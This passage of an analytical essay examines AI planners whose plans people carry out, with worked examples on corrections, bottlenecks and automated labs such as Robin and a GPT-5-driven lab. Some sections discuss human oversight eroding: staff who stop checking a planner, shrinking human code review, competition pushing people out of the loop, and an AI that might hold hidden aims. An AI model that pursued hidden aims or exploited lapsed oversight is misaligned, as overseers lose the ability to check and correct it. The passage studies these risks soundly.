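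The most important difference for the blender company is that the people carrying out its plans are not novices. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts get more from a model because they can ask precise questions and recognise a bad answer. A trained toolmaker may therefore gain more from an AI planner than these students did, but the trial didn't test that.

### The cost of a complete specification

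A planner could try to fill the gaps by writing much more. Programmers have long objected that a specification detailed enough to remove every doubt takes as much work to write as the program. Gabriella Gonzalez defended this objection in *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (2026), a post on her blog Haskell for all. Her main example is Symphony, a program from OpenAI that manages AI coding agents. OpenAI published a specification for it and invited people to have their own agents build it in any programming language.

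Gonzalez pointed out that much of the specification already reads like code, with formulas, lists of database fields and whole algorithms. She then asked an AI coding agent, Claude Code, to build Symphony from it in the language Haskell. The result had several bugs, and even after the agent fixed them, the program made no progress on a very simple test task. She concluded that a document vague enough to be easy to write leaves gaps that a coding agent won't fill reliably, and that filling those gaps turns the document into code.

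Her test was a single attempt in a less common language. The specification was also only a sixth as long as OpenAI's own version of the program, so it could still save work if an agent wrote most of the program and a programmer finished it.

*All You Need is Specs?* (2026) describes the opposite result. The post announces a small software library that contains no code, only a description and a set of tests for five functions that turn dates into phrases such as "3 hours ago". The library's creator reports that it works in seven programming languages. This is a much easier case, since AI systems have seen many similar programs and the tests show at once whether a new version is right.

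The objection is also less convincing for physical products. A complete computer program can be copied and run at almost no cost, but someone still has to make a jug from even a perfect description of one. It is more useful to compare the work of writing the description with the work it saves. If a test protocol takes 40 hours to write and saves the laboratory three hours on each sample, it will have saved more time than it took to write by the fourteenth sample.

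Instructions can be shorter when the people carrying them out are trained. A drawing can call for an M6 bolt because the toolmaker knows the term and an international standard gives the dimensions of the thread. Standard parts also shorten instructions. The blender company can buy a finished motor without knowing how to wind one, much as one British laboratory bought a TEA laser after failing to build its own. A foundry's rules help chip designers in the same way. Many details also don't need to be specified, as in the banister rail example.

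All this works only if the planner knows what the executor knows. As a partial solution for AI agents, *Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) suggests marking whatever a set of instructions leaves unsettled. If a request to rebook a flight doesn't give the new meeting time, the instructions should tell the agent to ask for it. The same could work between an AI planner and a toolmaker. A note on a drawing might tell him that the wall thickness near the handle is a guess and that he should check before cutting the mould. The paper offers a framework without experiments, and this method can't mark a gap that nobody has noticed. For example, the people who drew the laser's circuit diagram would have had no reason to mark the wire as uncertain.

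### Answering questions during the work

An AI planner can keep helping after it delivers the plan. A toolmaker could hold a warped jug up to a camera, describe what happened and ask what to change. This is the best reply to the laser and photocopier studies, in which people learned mainly from conversations and visits. A model can offer some of that help at any hour, and it isn't a research rival with a reason to withhold information.

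Live guidance from a model would help most with details that nobody bothered to write down, since the model can supply as many as the toolmaker wants. It could also catch some gaps that neither side had thought about. A photograph of the laser bench would have shown the long wire, although the model would still have to identify its length as important. Skills that depend on touch are harder to convey. Emergency dispatchers can talk untrained bystanders through chest compressions by telephone, but the bystanders often press too lightly, and the dispatcher can't feel it.

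The trial by Hong and colleagues provides some evidence about this kind of help, because participants could question the models as they worked. They sent an average of 23 prompts a day, and 60% of participants uploaded at least one image. But those who uploaded more images were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, and neither were those who used the models more. People may send more photographs when they are in trouble, so this doesn't show that photographs are useless. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Watching someone's hands may teach some techniques better than exchanging text and photographs.

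Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without became more convinced that a model would have helped. Those with models may have noticed mistakes that the others could only have discovered by using one.

Hong and colleagues didn't compare a fixed protocol with the same protocol plus a model that answers questions, so their results can't separate the value of the answers from the value of the information. A better test for the blender company would give two groups of experienced technicians the same instructions and let only one group consult the model during the work. It should also measure how much time that group spends consulting the model and how often the model tells them to do something wrong, since a model that wrote a faulty protocol may well justify it when a technician asks.

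## How plans are corrected by results

When a toolmaker shows the planner a warped jug and asks what to change, the planner learns something it couldn't have known when it wrote the plan. Control engineers call measuring results and revising the plan as they arrive acting in *closed loop*, and following a fixed plan whatever happens acting in *open loop*. A thermostat runs in closed loop because it measures the room's temperature and switches the heating on or off in response. A toaster on a timer heats for two minutes whether the bread is fresh or frozen, so it runs in open loop.

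The blender company runs its launch in open loop if it orders 5,000 blenders a month for a year because that was the plan. Somebody can close the loop by comparing stock with sales every month and changing the order. The sales manager could do this without telling the planner, much as Soviet pushers corrected the official plan without telling Gosplan. The planner can revise the plan only if it receives the results.

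### How far an uncorrected plan drifts

Suppose the plan contains a figure for the cost of making one blender, and the real cost moves by a random amount each week. The weekly changes are independent, equally likely to go up or down, and have a typical size (standard deviation) of $\sigma$. Because they partly cancel out, the typical error in the plan after $n$ weeks is

$$\sigma\sqrt{n}$$

After 100 weeks without a correction, the typical error is 10 times the typical weekly change. If the company updates the figure every ten weeks, the typical error grows to $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2, times the weekly change before each update resets it to zero. With a typical weekly change of €0.20, the error reaches €2 without corrections and peaks at €0.63 with them.

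Corrections help even more when the changes all go in the same direction. If the cost rises by €0.20 every week, the plan's estimate is off by €20 after 100 weeks without updates, but never by more than €2 if someone updates it every ten weeks.

In practice, corrections are late and inexact. If the accounts take three weeks to reach the planner, each update is three weeks out of date, and the random error peaks at $\sqrt{13}$, or about 3.6, times one week's change. Errors in the accounts can do more damage. Suppose each new estimate of the cost is typically off by €0.80. A planner that replaces its figure every week will always be wrong by about €0.80, while an accurate figure left unchanged would take 16 weeks to become that inaccurate. The planner would do better to move its figure only part of the way towards each new estimate.

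### Why a plan can't cover every case

The planner could instead try to say in advance what to do after every possible result. If a project has ten steps and each can turn out in three ways, there are

$$3^{10} = 59{,}049$$

possible sequences of results. The planner would have to write 29,524 separate instructions, one for each point at which someone might need to know what to do next. At a page each, they would fill about 60 binders.

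Many of these branches can share an instruction. If only the numbers of good, middling and bad results matter, and not their order, the 59,049 sequences reduce to 66 cases. A test protocol can also cover many branches with one rule, such as "if the handle comes loose, thicken the joint by half a millimetre and test again". But the planner has to know beforehand which differences matter, and the plan has no branch for a result that nobody thought of, like the faint smell of hot plastic.

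In *Execution-time Response*, a panel discussion by Hammond, Agre and colleagues (1990), Richard Alterman recalled that early AI planning programs for robots worked out a complete plan and then handed it to a separate program that supervised the robot. This generally failed because the plan didn't provide for what might come up. Another panelist, James Firby, argued that a planner can't know in advance everything a robot will need to do, because it can't keep a complete and detailed model of the situations the robot will meet. His own system gave the robot a list of tasks, each with a test for success and several methods suited to different circumstances. The robot chose a method when it reached the task.

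The blender plan could use Firby's format. It could require the jug to survive a fall from 80 centimetres and suggest four ways of strengthening it, leaving the toolmaker to choose. This works as long as one of the four is good enough.

If the planner replans after each result, it needs to write only ten instructions, one for each step the project reaches. It still has to plan ahead, because some preparations must start early. A new mould takes ten weeks, so the company may want to reserve time with the toolmaker before it knows whether the current jug will pass.

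Replanning also turns the planner's single artifact task into a series of ten, and the planner can't finish each document until somebody has carried out the previous one. A reviewer can still inspect each document separately, but the managers now have ten decisions to make instead of one. They may read later revisions less carefully than the first plan.

### Choosing what to find out next

A planner in a closed loop can also ask for particular information. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern argues that a system that can choose its own observations learns more from less data than one that has to use whatever it is given. Karnofsky's tool was the second kind because it drew on a fixed data set.

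A simple example is a search for a threshold. Suppose identical blender jugs survive a fall of 64 centimetres and crack at 128, and the company wants to know to the nearest centimetre where they start to crack. If the laboratory fixed all the heights in advance, it would have to drop 63 jugs, one from each whole centimetre in between. By choosing each height after seeing the last result, it can start at 96 centimetres, then go to 112 if the jug survives or 80 if it cracks. Each test halves the remaining range, so six jugs are enough.

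More generally, narrowing the range to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its original size takes about $1/\varepsilon$ tests with a fixed plan and $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ with this kind of search. Machine-learning researchers call the second approach *active learning*. Gwern calls this a toy problem, and real jugs would vary enough to reduce the advantage.

The search uses fewer jugs but more rounds. If each round takes a week, the adaptive laboratory needs six weeks and the other needs one. A compromise is to drop seven jugs at evenly spaced heights, then seven more within the gap where the cracking starts. That takes 14 jugs and two weeks, so a single correction gives most of the saving in jugs.

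Gwern also points to *sequential tests*, in which people look at the data as they come in and stop when they have enough. Suppose a laboratory plans to test 50 samples and reject the design if more than two break. If the first three break, it can stop, because the other 47 can't change the result. More elaborate versions stop once the evidence is strong enough in either direction, as some clinical trials do. The company has to set the stopping rule beforehand, because people who stop as soon as the results look good will approve too many bad designs.

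A related problem, the *multi-armed bandit*, is named after slot machines. A gambler has several machines that pay out at unknown rates and wants to win as much as possible while finding out which is best. The blender company would face this problem if it had two advertisements to show to 1,000 people, one of which sells to 5% of viewers and the other to 10%. If it splits the audience evenly, it can expect 75 sales. If it shows each advertisement to 100 people and then uses whichever did better for the other 800, it will pick the better one about nine times in ten and can expect about 91 sales.

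Gwern claims that adaptive methods are also better at identifying the best option. This advantage is most useful when there are many options, because the company can drop the clearly bad ones early and spend the rest of its budget comparing those that are close. With only two advertisements, an even split is already close to the best way to learn which is better.

These arguments support giving a planner the results of its plans more clearly than they support letting an AI system act. Dropping a jug from 96 centimetres yields the same information whether the planner moves a robot arm or asks a technician to do it. A planner that only writes documents can therefore have much of the advantage Gwern describes, provided people run the tests it asks for and report the results.

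For some skills, a planner that depends on people to carry out its plans will get too few observations to learn from. One of Gwern's examples is AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, which first learned to predict the moves in human games and then went from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself. It did this inside a computer, over far more games than people could have played on its behalf. A robot arm learning to grip objects likewise has to try a movement, see the result and adjust, many times.

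### Scientists running an AI system's experiments

FutureHouse, a non-profit research organisation in San Francisco, built a system called Robin that chooses experiments for people to run. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Robin*, describe how they used it to look for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness:

1. The researchers gave Robin the name of the disease. It reviewed 151 papers, proposed ten possible mechanisms, and picked one to study: the ability of a layer of cells behind the retina to clear away debris.
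2. After reviewing about 400 more papers, Robin suggested 30 existing drugs and ranked them by having a language model compare them in pairs. The researchers tested the top five on cells in a dish. Robin analysed the data and found that one, Y-27632, increased the clearing of debris.
3. Robin proposed measuring which genes became more active in cells treated with Y-27632. The researchers did so, and Robin found a threefold increase for a gene involved in removing fats from cells.
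4. Robin suggested more drugs in light of the first results, and the researchers tested ten. The best was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma. It belongs to the same class of drugs as Y-27632.

There were two rounds of drug tests and one follow-up experiment. *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first round tested ten drugs, not five. It also says that people carried out the physical experiments but the "intellectual framework was entirely AI-driven".

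Robin relied on people at several stages. It supplied outlines of experiments, which people had to turn into protocols. It had specified material from the eye's light-sensing cells as the debris in one experiment, but the researchers used fluorescent beads because those were available. Its data analysis became reliable only after specialists wrote careful prompts, and the search continued until a person was satisfied with a candidate.

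The size of the main result is also in doubt. In Robin's analysis, ripasudil increased the clearing of debris 7.5-fold, while a human analysis of the data found a 1.75-fold increase. Ghareeb and colleagues took the difference between the results for Y-27632 and ripasudil as a sign that Robin can refine its ideas from one round to the next. But they tested ripasudil at five times the concentration of Y-27632, and acknowledged that a definitive comparison would require testing more doses. They also didn't test a second batch of drugs chosen without using the first results, so the experiment can't show how much the feedback helped.

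Others questioned whether the idea was new. One of the papers Robin found had already reported that Y-27632 helps this kind of cell clear debris. According to The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, people on Twitter called the discovery obvious in retrospect. FutureHouse replied that, as far as it knew, nobody had proposed this class of drugs for the dry form of the disease, but accepted that the finding was not a leap comparable to AlphaGo's most famous move.

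*Nature* published a revised version in May 2026. The preprint had claimed to automate "the key intellectual steps of the scientific process" and to have found a novel treatment. The new abstract claims only to automate hypothesis generation and data analysis, and calls the drugs "promising" candidates (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Robin (it’s happening)*, 2026). FutureHouse had meanwhile confirmed some of the work in human cells taken more directly from the eye.

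*Nature* published a paper on Google's AI co-scientist the same day. Its AI agents propose, criticise and rank hypotheses, while scientists set the question and decide which suggestions to test. Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) notes that Robin goes further because it can also evaluate some kinds of experimental data. Google's tests essentially went from a list of ideas to the laboratory only once. Some of the drugs the co-scientist proposed for a type of leukaemia slowed cancer cells in a dish, and some of its targets for liver scarring gave good results in small pieces of lab-grown liver tissue.

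In the best-known test, José Penadés, who studies drug-resistant bacteria at Imperial College London, asked the co-scientist a question that his team had already answered but not yet published, so no new experiment was involved. It suggested that the bacteria were using pieces of viruses that infect them, as the team had concluded. The team said that having this hypothesis at the start would have saved years.

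ArnoldIT's *Google AI* (2025), a blog post relaying criticism from *New Scientist*, objects that the system had been given a 2023 paper by the same team containing a version of the hypothesis. It also repeats a claim that scientists had already studied the liver drugs for that use. Imperial College London's *Google's AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers* confirms that the system's sources included research papers and private documents that people submitted by hand, though it doesn't name them. If the 2023 paper was among them, the co-scientist may still have saved the team time, but it had less to discover than the first reports suggested.

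The Virtual Lab's designs, from Stanford University and the Chan Zuckerberg Biohub, also went through one round of laboratory testing. A person set the agenda for a series of meetings between AI agents, which played a lead scientist, several specialists and a critic. The agents decided to modify four known nanobodies (small antibody fragments) so they would attach to newer variants of the coronavirus, and chose which modelling programs to use. People then made and tested 92 designs. More than 90% could be produced in usable form, and two attached better to recent variants.

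How much of this was the agents' achievement is debatable, since they started from known nanobodies and relied on existing modelling programs. Attaching to a virus protein in a laboratory test also falls far short of protecting a patient. The project shows little about learning from results, because the agents didn't get to design a second batch after seeing how the first one did.

### A laboratory run by robots

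In 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported a project in which robots did most of the work between one plan and the next. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe how they connected the language model GPT-5 to Ginkgo's automated laboratory. The task was to make a fluorescent test protein more cheaply by *cell-free protein synthesis*, which mixes DNA with the contents of broken-open bacteria and many chemicals.

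GPT-5 filled in a design for a plate with 384 small wells, which held 78 different mixtures in four copies each, along with samples for comparison. A program checked that the laboratory could physically make the mixtures, much as a chip foundry checks a layout against its design rules. Robots then combined the ingredients, kept the plates at the right temperature and measured the glow, and software sent the results back to GPT-5. People still prepared and loaded the supplies. They also changed quite a lot from one step to the next:

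| Step | Plates | What was different |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146 | GPT-5 had no earlier results. People changed some ingredient solutions after it noted that copies of the same mixture varied widely. |
| 1 | 32 | GPT-5 had the results of step 0. |
| 2 | 64 | People began adding ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested. |
| 3 | 48 | People improved the DNA and the bacterial extract. GPT-5 got internet access, more data and a paper describing the previous record. |
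| 4 | 62 | The approach was similar to step 3. |
| 5 | 128 | People introduced a new way of scoring. |

Smith and colleagues count 29,527 different mixtures over six months, while OpenAI reports more than 36,000. The best mixture made the protein for $422 a gram, compared with $698 for the previous record, and yielded 27% more of it.

The $422 figure comes from small tubes that people filled by hand to check the most promising mixtures. In the robots' plates, the same mixture yielded less than a tenth as much protein per litre, probably because less oxygen reached it. The $698 figure comes from the earlier paper, not from a new test alongside GPT-5's mixtures. Because people improved the DNA and the extract halfway through, nobody can say how much of the saving came from GPT-5's choices.

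Even so, GPT-5 received far more information than Robin did. Robin's two rounds covered 15 treatments, while GPT-5's six steps covered tens of thousands of mixtures. Those six steps took six months, a pace people could have managed too. The robots mainly helped by running many more tests in each step.

This would be harder to do with the blender. The laboratory could test hundreds of plastic samples automatically, but each new jug design needs a mould that takes weeks to cut, and a launch in Portugal happens only once.

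### When repeated planning becomes agency

If the planner receives every result and issues every next instruction, the difference between advising and acting becomes less clear. One can write the planner as a rule $\pi$ that turns the history so far into the next instruction, where $a$ stands for an instruction and $o$ for the result that people report:

$$a_t = \pi(a_1, o_1, a_2, o_2, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1})$$

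The same formula describes an AI system that controls a robot. If people do exactly what they are told, the formula stays the same when reliable robots replace them. An obedient company is then doing the job of the "master" program that Karnofsky and Tallinn discussed. Kristian Hammond, another member of the 1990 panel, wrote that his group began to call its work the study of agency after it turned to combining planning with action.

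In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James compared Romeo with iron filings to show what makes something purposeful. A magnet attracts the filings, but if a card is in the way, they just press against it. Romeo will climb a wall or find another way round to reach Juliet. A fixed plan is like the filings, because it stops when a supplier refuses an order. A planner that receives a report of the refusal can propose another supplier, then a different motor, then a redesigned housing, and still reach the same goal.

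*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* applies this sort of reasoning to Google Maps, Karnofsky's example of a tool. Many drivers follow its directions and change the traffic by doing so. Gwern calls these drivers "appendages" of the program. Google Maps can make traffic worse if it sends each driver along the route that looks quickest for that driver alone.

The opposite view is that people who carry out a plan are more than the planner's hands, because they can question it, change it or stop. A doctor may see every test result and write every prescription for years, but the patient can still ask why, get a second opinion or not take the pills. Likewise, FutureHouse's researchers swapped the debris for beads and stopped when they were satisfied. Nature Asia reports that both FutureHouse and Google say a scientist would always be in the loop.

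The kind of system that produces the instructions also matters. FutureHouse first built Robin to decide which of its component programs to use, but Robin nearly always used them in the same order, so the researchers rewrote it as a fixed sequence. Little in such a sequence could be called an aim. Drexler's point that planning is a bounded task applies here too, because the company could give each revision to a fresh copy of a model with no memory and no stake in what happens afterwards.

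Even if a fresh copy of the planner writes each plan, the series of plans can still lead toward one goal. The project's records and the company's original prompt would carry that goal from one copy to the next. Similarly, a ship that changes navigators every hour can still reach port if each one reads the log and the sailing orders before setting a course.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. The formula and James's test concern whether the company and its planner together steer towards a goal. They plainly can, and the less the people choose for themselves, the more of the steering the planner does. But this doesn't show whether the AI system has aims of its own. Robin could have guided FutureHouse's researchers without having any, and a system with hidden aims might have suggested the same drugs.

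In the terms of *Decomposing Agency*, the planner already has planning capacity, and a steady flow of results also gives it most of the situational awareness. Staff keep the legal and physical ability to act, but if they stop using their own judgment, that ability passes to the planner in practice. This could happen in the second round if nobody reads the revised plan, or never if managers keep choosing between real alternatives.

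The blender company could look at how often its staff depart from the planner's instructions, and why. If staff have carried out the last 200 instructions unchanged, the instructions may be excellent, or staff may have stopped checking them. The company could test this by slipping in an instruction that is obviously wrong but harmless, such as an order for packaging two sizes too small, and seeing whether anyone objects before the order reaches the printer.

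## How human execution limits speed

An AI planner can revise a launch plan in minutes, but the toolmaker still needs ten weeks to cut a mould. Suppose the blender launch takes 100 weeks, with 30 spent on planning and documents and 70 on everything else. If an AI system does the planning and documents ten times faster, that work takes three weeks and the company saves 27. Even if that work took no time, the launch would still take 70 weeks.

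This is an example of *Amdahl's law*, named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, who reasoned in 1967 about how much several processors could speed up a program. If a step takes up a fraction $p$ of the original time and somebody makes it $s$ times faster, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + \frac{p}{s}}$$

If planning takes 30 weeks of a 100-week launch ($p = 0.3$) and becomes ten times faster ($s = 10$), the whole launch is 1.37 times as fast. However large $s$ gets, the overall speedup $S$ never exceeds $1/0.7$, or about 1.43. Making planning another ten times faster would save 2.7 more weeks, while doubling the speed of everything else would save 35.

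### Waiting for a reviewer

Some of the 70 weeks is waiting. Suppose 20 of the launch documents need approval, one after another, from the same manager, who takes a day on average to check each one. If documents reach her at random and some take much longer to check than others, a standard formula from queueing theory gives the average wait before she starts on one:

$$W = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\, t$$

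Here $t$ is the average time she needs for a review and $\rho$ is the share of her working time that she spends on reviews. If she gets 2.5 documents a week from all the company's projects, $\rho$ is 0.5 and each document waits a day. The 20 reviews then take eight weeks, half of which is waiting.

If drafts became so easy to produce that staff sent the manager 4.5 documents a week, she would be busy 90% of the time and the average wait would rise to nine days. This would add 32 weeks to the launch, more than the 27 weeks that faster planning saved. A second manager who took half the documents would bring the wait back below a day. If staff sent more than five documents a week and she had no help, she would never catch up.

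In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a software company set a goal of using AI tools to double engineers' productivity within a year. He measured productivity in *pull requests*, which are sets of code changes that developers submit for review before they are added to the main program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 of the company's pull requests, using records on 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

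The average developer went from 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. The company's total more than tripled, but the number of people reviewing grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Review changed a lot over the same period:

| Share of pull requests | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI system | about 19% | about 84% |
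| Given a written comment by a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |

In the queueing formula, if a reviewer is already busy half the time, doubling their work makes the queue grow without limit. The company avoided this mainly by handing review to AI systems, and late in the study it also began approving some pull requests automatically. Even so, pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to final decision than others of similar size by the same developer in the same month. The AI-labelled pull requests may have been more complicated in ways that He and colleagues couldn't measure.

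Developers didn't undo a larger share of their changes, so there was no sign of a sudden drop in quality, though this measure misses many defects. It is unclear how much of the doubling in output came from AI, because developers chose when to start using it. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started, and accounted for other trends by looking at colleagues whose AI use didn't change over the same months. Their main estimate is a gain of about 1.5 times. The company didn't limit spending on AI tools, so most other companies would probably gain less.

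Human review has declined less elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, mostly prominent AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no trace of AI, roughly the same share as in early 2024. The rate for pull requests with AI-written code was typically eight percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few prolific developers may account for it. Among "fleet operators", who appear to run many AI agents at once, the rate fell from about 50% to 40% or less.

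### More code and slightly more software

Doubling the number of pull requests doesn't necessarily double what anyone gets from them. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured later stages of software development. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and matched those who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier.

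AI tools raised the number of *commits*, or saved sets of changes, by as much as 180%. Releases of finished software rose by only 30%. These two figures aren't quite comparable, because the 180% includes agents that work alone for long periods and Demirer and colleagues couldn't measure those agents' effect on releases. Without them, commits rose by about 140%. For agents that work alongside a developer, the effect shrinks at every stage:

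| What they counted | Increase |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 741% |
| Files changed | 187% |
| Commits | 109% |
| Pull requests | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 26% |
| Releases | 20% |

The first figure probably exaggerates the gain in useful work, since coding agents tend to write longer code than people do. But the increase continues to shrink after that, which Demirer and colleagues attribute largely to the human work needed at later stages. In their model, if the output of one stage grows by a factor $A$ and people put the same effort into the next stage, the output of that next stage grows by

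$$G = \left[\theta A^{\rho} + (1-\theta)\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}$$

Here $\rho$ is only shorthand and is unrelated to the manager's workload. The number $\theta$ measures how strongly the next stage depends on the output of the one before, and $\sigma$ measures how easily more of that output can make up for a shortage of human effort. If $\sigma$ is 0.5, the formula is the same as Amdahl's law with $\theta$ in place of $p$. Demirer and colleagues estimate that $\sigma$ is about 0.25, which gives a lower ceiling. With $\theta = 0.3$, even unlimited code would raise the next stage's output by only 13%, compared with 43% under Amdahl's law, because people still need time to check the code and put it together.

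Across four places where people download software, including Apple's and Google's app stores, new apps have become more common since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't risen in any of the four. The additional apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them. The data also leave out programs that companies write for their own use.

People can try and like only so many apps, no matter how many reviewers approve. A blender company would face a similar limit if it used its AI planner to launch 12 models a year instead of one, because few kitchens need a second blender. It could make better use of the planner's speed by having it draft 12 launch plans for one blender and choosing the best. The company would still launch only one product, so counting products would not show the benefit.

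### Competition and the human step

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* uses Amdahl's law to argue that competition will push people out of the process. In the blender launch, work other than planning takes 70% of the time at first and 96% once planning is ten times faster. As AI systems improve, the people who remain account for more of the delay, and a company gains more by replacing them. Gwern thinks a company may replace them even if the replacement is worse in other respects.

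Gwern's main example is high-frequency share trading by computer programs, where Drexler also expected people to hand over the decisions. If a person accounts for half the delay in each decision, the firm can at most double its trading speed while keeping that person, and its rivals will get the best trades. Removing people is also risky. In 2012 faulty software cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $400 million in about 45 minutes, before staff could find and stop the problem.

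People can also make the results worse. For some years, chess players who teamed up with programs did better than the programs alone. By Gwern's account, from around 2007 these teams increasingly lost because of the human player's mistakes, sometimes a slip of the mouse. Gwern adds that customers want outcomes, and gives the example of drivers, who use Google Maps to get somewhere and would happily skip the driving. Regulation and the fear of rare disasters might slow or stop the shift away from human execution, but Gwern thinks the pressure for it will always be there.

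The pressure to remove people from a process depends on how long the other steps take. If a program needs a thousandth of a second to choose a trade and a person needs a second to confirm it, removing the person makes the trade about 1,000 times faster. Removing the manager's reviews from the original blender launch saves eight weeks out of 100, which makes the launch only 1.09 times as fast. A rival without those reviews might reach the shops before Christmas when the company didn't, which could be worth a lot of money, but in most years the company could keep its manager and still compete.

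When physical work sets the pace, replacing the person who makes the decisions does little to speed it up. Molten plastic, for example, takes just as long to cool whether a robot or a toolmaker is handling it. Competition in such work is more likely to replace labour. Someone on a 40-hour week works less than a quarter of the week's 168 hours, so a machine running nonstop at the same speed would finish in about a quarter of the time, although any waiting period set by law would be just as long.

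### RAND's two worlds

The cost of keeping AI systems in a supporting role could add up across an economy. In *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2025) tried to estimate this cost by comparing two extreme scenarios.

In *Tool World*, AI systems make each human researcher 10% to 90% more productive, and the resulting ideas gradually raise output, but the systems never replace a worker or a researcher. In *Agent World*, AI agents also work and do research on their own, and each can do the work of one to ten people. Their number grows with the stock of computing hardware, and can grow faster once they become able to copy themselves, which happens between 2026 and 2030.

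Since nobody knows most of these values, Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations of the years 2025 to 2045 with different combinations.

| Scenario | Average growth per year | Median growth per year | Average size of economy in 2045 (no AI = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

On average, Agent World's economy ends up about 3.6 times as large as Tool World's, though a few runs with explosive growth raise this average a lot. At the median growth rates, Agent World's economy would be about 1.7 times as large after 20 years. In 2% of the simulations, Tool World's economy ends up slightly larger.

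The results depended most on how many AI workers a given amount of hardware can support, which Sytsma varied by a factor of a thousand. The share of national output spent on computing hardware was also important. Agent World gained little in simulations where agents made up less than a quarter of all researchers, and far more where they made up over 90%.

Much of the gap in growth between Tool World and Agent World follows from their definitions. Sytsma acknowledges that Tool World grows slowly because the model assumes that its human population limits it. Agent World has no such limit because its agents can fully replace human labour. Demirer and colleagues found that AI output and human effort are poor substitutes, which is compatible with Sytsma's assumption because current coding tools still depend on people. But Sytsma points out that Agent World would grow much more slowly if human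 work remained essential there. The model also assumes that the agents are safe and that the economy adjusts to them without disruption.

Having people carry out an AI system's plans differs from Tool World. A planner that did most of a laboratory's thinking could make its researchers several times as productive, well beyond the 90% that Sytsma allows, while people still ran every experiment. The speed of progress would probably fall somewhere between the two scenarios. The model can't show where, because it doesn't include the time that experiments, moulds or approvals take.

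Sytsma also calculates that Tool World's other benefits, such as greater safety, would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times the economy's 2025 output to justify choosing it. Sytsma considers this a fairly low bar if autonomous AI carries a risk of catastrophe, although the estimate counts only the growth lost by 2045.

### Which slow steps can people avoid?

Amdahl's law limits the speedup to 1.43 times only if the other work still takes 70 weeks, and Drexler doubts that it will. In *The Bypass Principle* he accepts that complicated work and slow organisations hold AI back, but he expects its more advanced uses to bypass these obstacles.

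Some of the speed-up envisioned in *The Platform* comes from AI systems taking over most of the transport, assembly and setup while people give directions. But *The Platform* also mentions AI-designed machines that make a single product very quickly, and people could build and run those themselves.

The blender company could shorten a lot of the launch with its own staff doing all the physical work. These figures are made up, but the changes are ordinary ones:

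| Work | Weeks before | Weeks after | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning and documents | 30 | 3 | The AI planner writes the documents |
| Reviews | 8 | 3 | The manager sets limits in advance and reviews only what goes beyond them |
| Moulds | 20 | 10 | The toolmaker tries out 3D-printed jugs first, then cuts one set of moulds instead of two |
| Tests | 14 | 8 | The laboratory tests several samples at once |
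| Production and delivery | 28 | 21 | The factory adds a second shift |

The launch now takes 45 weeks, so it is 2.2 times as fast. Most companies already know these methods. An AI planner could help by working out which of them suit a particular project and tracking the extra work done in parallel.

Some of the changes cost money or add risk. If the toolmaker starts cutting a mould before the tests are finished, the company may save ten weeks. But if there is a one-in-four chance that the tests force a redesign and waste the €80,000 mould, the expected loss is €20,000. That risk could be worth taking for a product with a Christmas deadline, but not for one that can wait.

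The changes to review also differ in how much they leave people to decide. A manager who lets the toolmaker spend up to €80,000 without asking has made the decision in advance, and she can lower the limit if he misuses it. He's software company also removed a delay by approving code automatically, but nobody there had decided whether the particular code change was a good idea. The first method is better for anyone who wants people to check the planner's work, even if it saves less time.

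Other steps are hard to avoid however the company organises the work. If a motor has to run for 500 hours to show that it lasts, the test takes about three weeks whether the laboratory runs one motor or 20. A simulation can rule out bad motors beforehand, but the company still needs the real test to check the simulation. The first customers also need time to use their blenders before anyone can learn which parts wear out.

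Legal steps vary more in how long they take. A blender maker in the EU can itself declare that its product meets the electrical safety rules, so it can start selling without waiting for a regulator. A company with a new medicine must wait for a regulator's approval, and the trials that come first often take years.

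## A new drug, from first idea to approval

Drug companies already work largely through documents that other people carry out, partly because the law requires it. Before a company gives a new drug to anyone, it has to send a regulator a written plan for the trial, and it often pays a contractor to run the trial. The outcome goal is an approved drug that doctors can prescribe. A company usually gets there in this order:

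1. Researchers choose a *target*, usually a protein that seems to contribute to the disease. They write up the evidence, and biologists test the idea in cells and animals.
2. Chemists design molecules that might act on the target. Laboratory staff make and test them until the company selects one as its *candidate*.
3. The company writes plans for safety studies, and laboratories carry them out on cells and animals.
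4. The company sends a regulator the results and a plan for the first human trial. In the United States this package is an *investigational new drug application*, or IND, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has 30 days to object.
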